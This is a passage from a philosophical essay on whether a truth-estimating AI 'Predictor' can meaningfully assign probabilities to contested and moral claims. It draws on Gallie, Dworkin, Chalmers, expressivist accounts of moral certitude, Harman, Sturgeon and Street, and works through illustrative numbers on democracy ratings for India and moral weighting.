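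Neither interpretation makes the 0.5 a probability that the friend's claim is true. It could be one only if the set of possible worlds included pairs that are physically identical and differ only in whether "extinct" covers uploaded people. The Scientist AI's mathematics allows such pairs, as it allows a hidden threshold for "tall". But if there is no fact about whether "extinct" covers uploaded people, the claim has no truth value for the 0.5 to estimate.

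Wentworth replies that the variables in a Bayesian reasoner's model don't have to represent anything outside it. He imagines a program that receives images from his webcam but is certain it lives in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. Its variables would not correspond to anything in his room. That seems right about Bayesian reasoning in general, and a latent variable for meaning can help a system predict conversations. But a truth-estimating AI has to meet a stricter standard, because its users take the output to be about the world. Ngo's objection therefore holds for such an AI, whether or not degrees of truth are the best alternative.

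Perhaps the friend would just pick a definition. People are much less willing to do that with words like "art", "justice" and "democracy".

### Gallie's contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie compared two disagreements about a painting. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, both presumably know what "oils" means, and one of them is wrong about the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may know everything about the paint and still disagree about what "work of art" properly means. Gallie thought that some concepts lead to endless disputes of the second kind, and that these disputes can be reasonable.

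He illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style. For example, one relies on the speed of its bowling and another on direction. There are no points or judges, and "the champions" means the team that plays the game best. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to convert everyone else. At any time one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams may admit this, but they don't accept that it makes that team the best.

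Gallie gives seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It is used to credit someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some understanding of their criteria.
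6. All sides trace their use back to an original example, or exemplar, whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides helps to keep up or develop what was good in the exemplar.

In the championship, the exemplar is an earlier team that everyone agrees played the game as it should be played. It bowled fast, straight and with spin, and its admirers have since disagreed about which of these mattered most.

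Gallie's real examples are art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. Democracy could mean primarily that a majority of citizens can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens take a continuous and active part in politics. Many people in the West would treat the first as an absolute requirement. Gallie thinks this is a mistake, because it treats a truth about how democracy developed in the West as a condition for democracy anywhere. The exemplar of democracy is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and he points out that many different movements claim to have been inspired by the French Revolution.

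This differs from the case of the two cranes, where the engineer and the birdwatcher can both be right and neither would object to calling the machine a "tower crane". Supporters of rival views of democracy each claim the same word, and they give reasons that can carry weight with their opponents. Gallie describes a wavering supporter of one skittles team who sees a brilliant performance by another and changes sides. Loyal supporters of the first team aren't converted, but they may be shaken, and they can see why the waverer switched. Gallie thinks the switch can therefore be rational even though no general principle shows which team is best.

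Evidence can therefore properly affect how people apply the word without ever leading them all to the same answer. By studying such arguments, the Predictor could learn a lot about who is likely to be persuaded by what, but it would still have no agreed standard for deciding which use was correct.

### Contested or merely confused?

Gallie's critics doubted that essentially contested concepts differ from confused ones. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, quotes the political philosopher John Gray, who saw no evident way to distinguish such concepts from words that hide several different concepts. The philosopher Ernest Gellner had made the same complaint. If they are right, the two sides in an argument about democracy are using one word for different concepts, as the foreman and the birdwatcher were, and using two words would end the argument.

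Evnine replies that these critics neglect the exemplar. In his example, the Christian right in the United States associates Christianity with self-reliance and personal responsibility, while the Christian left associates it with charity and peace activism. Giving the two groups different names would satisfy neither, because each claims to be the true heir of a tradition that includes the Bible and Jesus. Evnine compares the dispute to a family fighting over who keeps the silver.

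He also compares contested words to words for natural kinds. According to a well-known theory, "water" refers to whatever is the same substance as the samples people first called water, even if nobody yet knows its chemistry. Similarly, "Christian" would apply to whatever is the heir of the original tradition. If there is only one heir, "This movement is Christian" could be true or false even while people disagree about it, so it would make sense to assign it a probability.

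The comparison between heirs and samples is the weak point. Chemists settled which clear liquids were water by discovering that water is H₂O, but it is hard to imagine a historical discovery that would settle which of two movements is the true heir of a tradition that contains elements of both. Evnine also warns against assuming that most political concepts belong in this group. Democracy fits less neatly than Christianity because its tradition has no single founding text or person, and Gallie questioned whether competition over the word was helping democracy or just making conflicts worse.

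*When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) describes two accounts of medical professionalism, both said to descend from the physician William Osler. One puts more weight on doctors' autonomy and the other on their accountability to the public. Bowker says that neither is wrong about the facts, and that deciding which value comes first is a moral judgement. A system that assigned a probability to "This doctor behaved professionally" might therefore have to make that judgement too.

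### Arguments that improve the concept

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* discusses the Florida recount after the 2000 US presidential election. Almost everyone involved appealed to the rule of law, including people who wanted opposite outcomes. Waldron stresses that "essentially" contested means that the disagreement concerns the core of the concept, not that the concept is "very" contested. By contrast, people who disagree about whether a borderline case counts as "tall" still agree about the clear cases.

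Waldron also suggests that some contested concepts refer to a solution people are still looking for. People may agree on the problem but disagree about what would solve it. For the rule of law, the problem is how to make laws govern instead of powerful individuals. On this view, such concepts don't need an exemplar. There is also more for a truth-estimating AI to assess, since whether a particular arrangement restrains officials is partly an empirical question. His later chapter, *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021), argues that disputes about a concept can help people understand and evaluate the systems they apply it to, although some just end in confusion.

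Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, distinguished a concept from people's conceptions of it. He imagined telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He would have some examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never thought of. If a child convinced him that one of his examples was fair, he would say that he had been wrong about fairness, not that he had changed the instruction.

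If Dworkin is right, the mixture formula estimates the wrong thing for such words. Its weights are supposed to represent how likely the speaker is to have had each definition in mind, but Dworkin meant his children to follow the best account of fairness even if it differed from his own. Knowing his definition would therefore not settle what he had told them to do.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin called concepts like this interpretive. People who share a practice argue about which account of it fits the practice and shows it in its best light, and he thought that such arguments generally have right answers. On that view, "Country X is a democracy" has a truth value even in disputed cases, and a system could assign each account a probability of being the best, though this would involve judging what is good about the practice. Traisbach (2021) draws a different lesson from Gallie and Dworkin,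 that proposing rival conceptions and arguing about them is a central function of these concepts, so the contest is not something to be "solved". A system that took this view would have no single best account to estimate.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and asking both sides to state their disagreement without it. If they can find another sentence they disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, then the dispute was not only about the word. If they can't, it probably was.

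He applies this to an example from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, which is one sense of "go round", but he never gets behind it, which is another. Once people have described what happens without using "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. A system could assign the claim a probability of 1 in the first sense and 0 in the second. Averaging these to 0.5 would give no information about the man or the squirrel.

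Chalmers recognises a limit to this test. Some words may be so basic that nobody can restate a dispute without them or a close synonym, and he suggests that the moral "ought" could be one of these. Failing to restate a dispute without such a word would not show that the dispute was verbal.

A dispute can also persist when people agree on all the relevant facts and know that they use a word differently. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One person uses "athlete" to include horses and the other doesn't, so each may be saying something true by their own definition. Plunkett and Sundell argue that the two still disagree, because each is recommending a way of using the word, and calling someone an athlete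 affects how much we admire them. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

One objection is that people in such arguments usually insist they are talking about athletes, not the word "athlete". Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers can do something without having an accurate theory of what they are doing. Their account seems to fit some disputes better than others, but where it does fit, the mixture formula doesn't address the main question, which is how people *should* use the word. A system could give "Secretariat was an athlete" a probability of 1 on one definition and 0 on the other, and both people would agree with it but still want to know which definition to use.

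### Is India a democracy?

Three organisations publish well-known ratings that bear on whether a country is a democracy. V-Dem is a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, Freedom House is an American non-profit organisation, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) belongs to the company that publishes *The Economist*. In their assessments of 2024, they described India like this:

| Organisation | What it assesses | Rating of India |
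|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Whether multiparty elections are free and fair in practice, together with conditions such as freedom of expression and association | Electoral autocracy |
| Freedom House | Political rights and civil liberties, with a score out of 100 | Partly Free (63) |
| EIU | Elections, government, participation, political culture and civil liberties, with a score out of 10 | Flawed democracy (7.29) |

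V-Dem calls a country an electoral autocracy if it holds multiparty elections but falls short of V-Dem's standard for a democracy. The EIU calls a country a flawed democracy if its score is above 6 and no higher than 8. Freedom House's main rating measures freedom, so a rating of "Partly Free" doesn't establish whether a country is a democracy.

If people who disagree about whether India is a democracy stop using the word "democracy", some of their disagreement remains, because it is about India. People who study the country agree that the governing party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election, but they dispute how much pressure the government puts on journalists and opposition politicians, and better evidence could change their minds. Another part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of democracy. "India falls short of V-Dem's standard for an electoral democracy"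 and "India scores above 6 on the EIU's index" can both be true, and a Predictor could give both a high probability.

The remaining dispute is over which standard should define "democracy". It matters to governments because being called a democracy brings prestige and sometimes invitations, as when the United States invited India to its Summit for Democracy in 2021. Earlier that year, V-Dem had reclassified India as an electoral autocracy and Freedom House had lowered its rating from Free to Partly Free. India's foreign minister dismissed such critics as self-appointed guardians of the world. Gallie described this combination of attack and defence in his fifth condition.

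Suppose a user enters "India was a democracy in 2024" and the system averages over the three standards. Allowing for measurement error, India might have a 0.05 probability of meeting V-Dem's standard and a 0.95 probability of meeting the EIU's. For Freedom House, the designers first have to decide whether a Partly Free country counts as a democracy. The probability on that standard is 0.95 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't.

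| Weights | Answer if Partly Free doesn't count | Answer if Partly Free counts |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| V-Dem a half, the others a quarter each | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| EIU a half, the others a quarter each | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Every number in the table is based on the same information about India. A user who sees 0.28 will conclude that India probably wasn't a democracy, as V-Dem's classification implies, and one who sees 0.73 will conclude that it probably was. Whoever chose the weights has taken a side in the dispute, even though the result looks like a neutral forecast.

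Equal weights depend on which definitions someone chose to include. Adding a fourth index that closely followed V-Dem's would lower the 0.35 to about 0.28 without adding a new fact about India. Weighting each definition by how many people use it measures popularity, and in Gallie's championship, having the most supporters never settled who the champions were. Weighting the definitions by their quality would come closer to what the user asked, but it requires a view about what makes a political system democratic.

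The weights matter much less for countries on which the definitions agree. Norway does very well on all three indices and North Korea does very badly, so any set of weights gives nearly the same answer for each country. If the user had V-Dem's definition in mind, the ambiguity is ordinary, and the system can use the weights to estimate what the user meant. It could also report a separate answer for each definition. But a user who knows all three definitions and asks whether India is *really* a democracy doesn't mean any particular one of them, so the system can't answer the question by estimating which one the user had in mind.

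## Moral and other normative claims

Normative claims, such as "Torture is wrong", are claims that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or that somebody ought to do it. A system could assess "India was a democracy in 2024" by giving a separate probability for each published definition of democracy. That doesn't work for "Torture is wrong", because people who disagree about it don't usually think they are choosing between definitions of "wrong". The system therefore has to give a probability for the claim itself or decline to answer. The meaning of that probability would depend on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true.

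### What a probability of 0.9 would mean

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true, and their truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them. On this view, a probability of 0.9 that torture is wrong is a credence about a fact. It resembles the 0.1 for the distant digit of pi more than the 0.05 for rain, since many realists think that basic moral principles hold in every possible world if they hold in any. The 0.9 would reflect unfinished moral reasoning. The truth of "Last night's interrogation was wrong" also depends on what happened last night.

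Error theory, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie defended in 1977, holds that moral claims are about objective requirements and that no such requirements exist. On this theory, "Torture is wrong" and "Torture is morally permissible" are both false, so anyone certain of the theory should give both a probability of 0. Suppose someone instead gives 0.90 to torture being wrong, 0.05 to its being permissible and 0.05 to error theory. "Torture is not wrong" then has a probability of 0.10, and a user who takes that as the probability that torture is permissible gets twice the correct figure of 0.05.

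For a relativist, a moral claim is true or false relative to a standard, such as the moral code of the speaker's society. The 0.9 is then the probability that the code forbids torture, which a system could estimate from laws, surveys and books if told whose code to use. But the user probably isn't asking about a code. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* describes a common objection to the simplest theory of this kind, on which "Stealing is wrong" means that the speaker disapproves of stealing. A brain scan could show that you disapprove of stealing, but that would not be a reason to think stealing is wrong. The same objection seems to apply to a survey of a society's moral code.

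Early non-cognitivists like A. J. Ayer thought that "Torture is wrong" expresses an attitude instead of a belief and states no fact. On that view, the 0.9 isn't the probability of anything. Later non-cognitivists, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, want to keep most of what people ordinarily say about morality. They can call "Torture is wrong" true because they think this is just another way of saying that torture is wrong. The sentence then has a truth value in one sense, but the Scientist AI design requires a stronger sense, in which a true statement describes a property of the world.

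David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about these views in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On whether moral judgements are beliefs, about 69% favoured cognitivism, the view that they are, and 21% non-cognitivism. A more detailed question gave roughly these results:

| View | Share who accepted it or leaned towards it |
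|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (moral facts are a kind of natural fact) | 32% |
| Non-naturalism (moral facts are a kind of their own) | 27% |
| Constructivism (moral truths depend on the attitudes or reasoning of agents) | 21% |
| Expressivism (a form of non-cognitivism) | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Relativism was not among the options, though some relativists might have chosen constructivism.

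A system might try to average over the metaethical views, but early non-cognitivism gives it no probability to include, because it holds that moral claims have no truth values. Suppose the system assigns 0.8 to moral claims having truth values, and 0.95 to torture being wrong if they do. Its final probability that torture is wrong then depends only on how it treats a missing truth value. If it counts a missing truth value as 0, the result is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If it answers only for the case where moral claims have truth values, the result is 0.95.

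### Certainty, importance and stability

People are more confident of some moral claims than of others. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, say that leading non-cognitivists accept this and want to explain it. Their difficulty is finding something in an attitude of approval or disapproval that could serve as a credence.

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) distinguishes three features of a moral judgement. Its certainty is how confident the person is in it. Its importance is how much the person thinks the matter counts. Its stability is how well the person's confidence would survive new information and further thought.

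How certain you are that an act is wrong can vary independently of how wrong you think it is and how stable your belief is. You might be nearly certain that white lies are slightly wrong, and only suspect that eating meat is very wrong. MacAskill and colleagues use the claim that insects have rights to distinguish certainty from stability. Someone who has hardly considered the claim might give it a low credence, then read a great deal about insects and keep the same credence, which is now much harder to change.

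The argument against non-cognitivism then runs as follows:

1. A moral judgement has a certainty, an importance and a stability, and each can change while the others stay the same.
2. According to non-cognitivism, a moral judgement is a desire or something similar.
3. A desire has a strength, and that strength can be more or less stable. It has no other feature that could help.
4. The stability of the desire can represent the stability of the judgement. Its strength must then represent both certainty and importance.
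5. A single quantity can't represent two things that vary independently.
6. So non-cognitivism can't account for all three features.

Cognitivists don't have this problem. For them, certainty is the strength of a belief and importance is part of what the person believes.

One reply is that when Mary judges that she should keep her promises, perhaps she desires to *desire* to keep them. The strength of her desire to keep them could be the importance, and the strength of her desire to have that desire could be the certainty. Smith objected that the opposite assignment would be just as reasonable. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a demon who threatens to harm your family unless you desire to keep your promises. You would badly want that desire, but the threat wouldn't make you any more certain that promises matter.

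### Improved selves and ideal advisors

*Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) explains moral judgements partly in terms of beliefs. On this view, when you wonder whether something is wrong, you wonder what an improved version of yourself would want, perhaps one who was very clever and knew all the facts. Your certainty is your confidence that this improved self would want you to act in a certain way, and the importance of the judgement is how strongly they would want it. Lenman is quite sure that an improved Lenman would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether he would want him to get married. The theory is still non-cognitivist because calling the other self "improved" expresses a desire to follow that self's wishes.

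*Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (Ridge 2003) gives a similar account in terms of an ideal advisor. People can have very different advisors in mind. Ridge mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect that distrusted reason and knowledge and, on one account, would have seen their fully informed selves as Satanic.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this explains only uncertainty about facts. You can be sure that a clever, fully informed version of you would approve of eating meat and still doubt whether that makes it right. This doubt isn't about what anyone would approve of. Ridge anticipated the problem and questioned whether ordinary people understand what it means to be more or less confident in their basic conception of the good. That seems hasty, since people seriously wonder whether happiness is all that matters, and they can be less certain of it than of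 2 + 2 = 4.

In 2007 Ridge tried to include this deeper uncertainty by adding the strength of your desire to follow the advisor relative to your other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that you could then become less certain of your moral views just by falling in love. Suppose the desire to follow the advisor has strength 6 and your other desires average 3, a ratio of 2. If love raises the average to 4, the ratio falls to 1.5. Using the absolute strength of the desire avoids this problem, but then a depression that weakened all your desires would also reduce your moral certainty. Ridge later abandoned the account.

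### Being for blame

Andrew Sepielli's 2012 reply uses an attitude that the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls "being for". On this view, to think that murder is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for murder. The strength of the attitude is your certainty that the act is wrong, and the severity of the blame is how important you think the wrong is. For example, someone who is strongly for mildly blaming tax evaders is very sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong.

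*Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson 2012) objects most directly that a person can be certain an act is wrong without being for blaming those who do it. A utilitarian might be certain that murder is wrong but oppose blaming murderers because blame reduces overall happiness. Depression is again a problem, since a listless person may be less strongly for praising charity work without doubting that it is right.

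Bykvist and Olson also ask what it would mean to be for something to degree 1. Credences have a maximum, but however much you want something, you could apparently want it more. Sepielli borrows the rule that a logical truth has probability 1, so on his account everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming". Anyone less than certain that promise-breaking is wrong must then be more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. They compare this to being more for "being happy or not being happy" than for being happy, which seems absurd.

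Even if the scale ran from 0 to 1, it is unclear how to compare degrees of being for with degrees of belief. Schroeder has suggested that to believe something is to be for proceeding as if it were true. Bykvist and Olson answer that the difficulties about depression and threats would then affect ordinary factual beliefs too.

Julia Staffel separates two tasks for the non-cognitivist. The first is to find an attitude that comes in degrees, which she thinks is fairly easy. The second is to explain why rational people's degrees of that attitude should obey rules like the probability axioms, and she examines whether non-cognitivists can adapt the standard arguments for those axioms. The second task seems harder, because it doesn't seem irrational to want coffee to degree 0.7 and no coffee to degree 0.6, even though these degrees sum to more than 1. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*,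 concludes that the usual arguments for the axioms mostly work for moral uncertainty, but only on the assumption that moral judgements are beliefs.

Another reply, in Makins's *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, is that moral doubt is ambivalence. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder compare some moral uncertainty to uncertainty about how to classify a borderline case. Bykvist and Olson argue in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017) that this classification account has the same problem as its predecessors. Ridge objects that people agonise over whether to reveal a friend's infidelity, but not over whether to call a man with thinning hair "bald".

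### Moral bets

Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, argues that non-cognitivists, like realists, can identify moral credences by the bets a person would accept, instead of looking for an extra feature of desires.

One of his examples is a choice between $500 for certain and a ticket that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it is not. If you were indifferent between them and valued every dollar equally, your credence p that lying is wrong would satisfy

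1000p + 100(1 − p) = 500,

which gives p = 4/9, or about 0.44.

Ridge admits that it is unclear what having such a preference would involve, since nobody expects a payout to depend on whether lying is wrong. So he imagines people who believe that something they care about does depend on it. A person who expects wrongdoing to be punished in an afterlife, and who lies anyway to gain something, is betting that lying isn't wrong. Someone who simply wants to do the right thing is making a similar bet.

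Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, say that critics had found all the earlier replies inadequate, and then turn to this reply. Its main advantage is that it treats moral and factual credences alike, so people can compare them. But Ridge also cites a remark by James Dreier that neither realists nor their opponents can really explain what it would be to *win* a bet on a fundamental moral claim. The bets you would accept can show how confident you are, but they don't show that there is a fact for your confidence to match.

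These accounts are even harder to apply to a Predictor. LawZero says that the Predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a particular moral principle, but does not care about the principle itself. On Sepielli's account, a system that isn't for or against anything has no moral credences. On Ridge's, the system would have to want something before it could bet. If non-cognitivists are right, the Predictor's 0.9 can't be its own moral confidence. It could still be an estimate of other people's attitudes, or of what an improved version of the user would approve of, which are both factual questions.

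### Pairs of worlds and norms

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) treats factual and moral statements together by pairing a possible world with a complete system of norms, which determines whether each possible act in each possible situation is forbidden. Each pair settles every factual and moral question. "This act is wrong" holds at a pair if the pair's norms forbid the act, given the facts in the pair's world. The content of the statement is the set of all pairs where it holds, much as the content of "I live on the tallest mountain" was a set of centred worlds.

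Suppose a company wants to release treated waste into a river, and the chance that this harms anyone is 0.3. One system of norms, A, forbids the release only if it causes harm, while another, B, forbids it regardless. Suppose also that A has a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, and that which norms are right has no bearing on whether the waste is harmful.

| | Harm (0.3) | No harm (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
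| Norms A (0.6) | 0.18, forbidden | 0.42, allowed |
| Norms B (0.4) | 0.12, forbidden | 0.28, forbidden |

The probability that the release is wrong is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.58.

The probability rises to 1 if tests show that the waste is harmful, and falls to 0.4, the weight on B, if they show that it is harmless. The weights on A and B stay at 0.6 and 0.4 either way, so testing the river cannot improve them. A second system with the same information about the river but a weight of 0.9 on A would have started at 0.37 and fallen to 0.1 if the tests showed that the waste was harmless.

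For a realist, the 0.4 is a credence that B is correct, and it needs evidence about morality. For Gibbard, the norms represent the state of mind of the person judging. Someone undecided between A and B has ruled out neither, but that isn't enough to give B a weight of exactly 0.4, so Smith's problem returns. Gibbard's later theory treats moral judgements as plans about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that plans come in degrees, and if they are right, this theory is affected too. Beddor tries to supply degrees by tying moral credence to how far a person plans to adopt attitudes like blame and resentment. Schwarz favours a similar structure, in which the truth of a moral statement depends on an ordering of what is morally better and worse. But he treats people's uncertainty about the ordering as genuine belief, and so gives up non-cognitivism.

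A developer could avoid this debate by taking the weights from a survey. If 60% of the public accept A and 40% accept B, 0.58 is the chance that a randomly chosen person's norms forbid the release, given the actual facts about the river. That probability is meaningful, but it is about the public's norms. The developer could also choose the weights directly, but would then be making a moral judgement about pollution on the user's behalf.

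In this model, accepting a moral statement as true can have the odd effect of changing the probability of a factual one. Someone who learns "The release is wrong" from an advisor they trust completely must discard the 0.42. The weight on B then rises to 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69, and the probability of harm rises from 0.3 to 0.30/0.58, or about 0.52. The rise in the probability of harm makes sense if the advisor has seen the test results. If the advisor knows no more about the river than anyone else, the listener has learned only about the advisor's norms, and the probability of harm should stay at 0.3.

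### The embedding problem

Pairs also help with an older difficulty about the meaning of moral sentences. Faraci, in *On Leaving Room for Doubt*, calls it the central objection to expressivism in the literature. It takes its name from the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Consider this argument:

1. If the waste harms someone, releasing it is wrong.
2. The waste harms someone.
3. Therefore releasing it is wrong.

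According to expressivists, line 3 expresses disapproval of the release. But someone can accept line 1 without disapproving of the release, for example because they think the waste is harmless, so the words "releasing it is wrong" don't express disapproval in line 1. The argument is obviously valid, which it couldn't be if the meaning of those words were the disapproval they express. They would then mean one thing in line 1 and another in line 3, and the argument would fail in the same way as one that used "crane" first for the machine and then for the bird.

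The problem matters for probability because the axioms require a number for every combination of statements. "The waste is harmless and releasing it is wrong" joins a factual statement to a moral one. If the first half gets a credence and the second expresses a desire, it is unclear what the whole should get. With Gibbard's pairs, the whole gets 0.28, the weight of the only cell where both halves hold. Line 1 gets probability 1 because both systems of norms forbid a harmful release.

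The pairs show which statements fit together, but expressivists still have to explain why the corresponding attitudes conflict. "Releasing it is not wrong" presumably expresses tolerance. Disapproval and tolerance of the same act seem to conflict, but not in the way beliefs with contradictory contents do. Schroeder introduced an attitude called "being for" to solve this. Being for blaming and being for *not* blaming are the same attitude towards incompatible things, so the conflict is in their contents. Sepielli then used the same structure for credences. Realists don't need this structure, because for them "wrong" describes the act in both lines.

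### Harman and Sturgeon on moral explanations

Even if realism is true, a system that learned from text would need evidence about which norms are correct. Bengio and colleagues argue that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, which would let the Predictor infer unobserved facts from what people say. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman gave a reason to doubt that this holds for moral beliefs.

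Harman compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone comes round a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and thinks this is wrong. The proton is part of the best explanation of why the physicist had that thought. To explain the second thought, we need the fire, the cat, and the observer's upbringing and feelings. Adding that the act really was wrong doesn't seem to explain anything more.

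Whether Harman is right could make a large difference to a Predictor's probabilities. For example, a Predictor might start with a probability of 0.5 for the claim "Burning cats for fun is wrong". If people would condemn the practice with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, one person's condemnation raises the probability to 0.9, and three independent condemnations raise it to 0.999. But if Harman is right, upbringing and feelings would lead people to condemn the practice with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many people condemn it.

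The records don't determine which calculation is right, because nobody observes the moral fact separately from people's judgements about it. A prior that favours short descriptions would tend to support Harman's version. If adding wrongness as a cause of what people say made a model ten bits longer, its prior odds would fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and better predictions would never offset this.

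Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people often cite moral facts as causes, and that many of these explanations seem good. For example, Hitler's moral depravity helps explain his actions, which in turn help explain why we think he was depraved. Sturgeon also discusses why a strong movement against slavery arose when and where it did. One explanation from historians is that slavery in the Americas was much worse than earlier forms.

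Sturgeon responds to Harman's argument by asking what the observer would have thought if the children's act had not been wrong. He points out that an act's wrongness depends on its other features. For the act not to be wrong, the children would have had to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the observer wouldn't have condemned that. In this sense the wrongness does make a difference to the belief. Sturgeon thinks Harman can avoid this result only by assuming from the start that our moral views are badly mistaken. The physicist also relies on background theory to infer a proton from a vapour trail, and nobody treats that as a reason to doubt that protons exist.

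This seems to be a good defence of moral explanations for someone who already has a roughly correct moral theory, but a Predictor has to find the theory. It could connect "wrong" to causing needless suffering, or to breaking the customs of the speaker's community. Burning the cat does both, and if the children had been stroking it they would have done neither, so Sturgeon's question doesn't help the Predictor choose between the two connections. It will raise the probability of whichever connection predicts more of what people say, which need not be the morally right one.

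### Evolution and shared error

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) raises a further doubt about whether people's moral judgements are good evidence, even when nearly everyone shares them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Ancestors who thought they had good reason to look after their children tended to leave more descendants than those who didn't. Street asks how a realist can explain the relation between this influence and the independent moral truth.

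If the evolutionary forces that shaped our moral judgements have no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had led us to it. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. If the realist says instead that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths, Street thinks that is a poor scientific hypothesis. Judging that you should look after your children makes you more likely to do so, which helps them survive whether or not the judgement is true. Adding moral truth to the explanation makes it more complicated without explaining more.

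Street concludes that realism is false, and that what is valuable depends on our attitudes. The realist David Enoch replies that survival is in fact good, so selection for survival would have pushed our values in roughly the right direction. Street's supporters answer that this assumes one of the judgements in question. Another realist reply, from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, is that selection doesn't easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as your own. That belief may therefore withstand Street's argument even if our preference for relatives doesn't.

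Shared influences are a problem for a Predictor for the same reason as the copied chemistry report. All human authors share an evolutionary history, and many also share a religion or a school system, so a thousand people who condemn an act may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent witnesses would. A laboratory measurement can expose a mistake that every chemistry author has repeated, but no instrument measures wrongness, and additional text mostly reflects the same influences.

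### When the number tracks endorsement

A variable labeled "Torture is wrong" could come to behave as if its label were "Most people who wrote about torture condemned it". It would fit almost all the data, including paraphrases and translations, because people who condemn torture in English mostly condemn it in French too.

The obvious test of whether the Predictor has learned only what people endorse is to compare its probabilities for what is wrong with its probabilities for what people condemn. If the two were nearly the same on every issue, that could mean the system has learned only what people endorse, or that most people are right about most moral questions. Where they differed, someone would need to know the moral truth to say which probability was better.

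Text also overrepresents people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. Suppose a developer trained a Predictor only on texts from before 1700, when most authors whose writing on slavery survives accepted it and very little writing by enslaved people had reached print. If the system had learned to follow how often authors endorsed a claim, it might assign 0.95 to "Slavery is permissible". A user in 1700 could not have told from the output that it was an estimate of opinion.

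## Claims that mix fact and value

A statistician can partly check the claim "The new shift rules made warehouse workers worse off", but only after deciding what counts as being worse off, which involves a value judgement. That judgement is easier to miss than the one in "Slavery is permissible", which is obviously a moral claim, so a user might wonder what a probability for it means.

### Thick terms and mixed claims

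Philosophers call words like "good" and "wrong" thin because people use them to evaluate things while describing them very little. A speaker who uses a thick term does both. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) gives "kind", "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples. If you call a prison guard cruel, you criticise him and tell people roughly what he did. "Healthy" and "safe" are thick in a less obvious way. An engineer who calls a bridge safe has estimated the chance that it will collapse and judged that chance acceptable.

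In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova introduces the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists define well-being in three main ways: as a good balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. Researchers who use the standard questionnaire in their field have adopted one of these definitions, perhaps without noticing. The definition also limits what they can find. Researchers can't identify a constant complainer whose life is going well by measuring life satisfaction, or a tortured artist whose life is going well by measuring emotions.

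Suppose, with invented figures, that a government relaxes its limits on night shifts in warehouses. Economists compare the workers with similar workers in regions that kept the limits. If the errors are normally distributed, the results might look like this:

| Measure | Estimated effect | Standard error | Probability that workers became worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2% higher | 1 percentage point | 0.02 |
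| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 0.05 lower | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Days of illness per year | 0.8 more | 0.4 | 0.98 |

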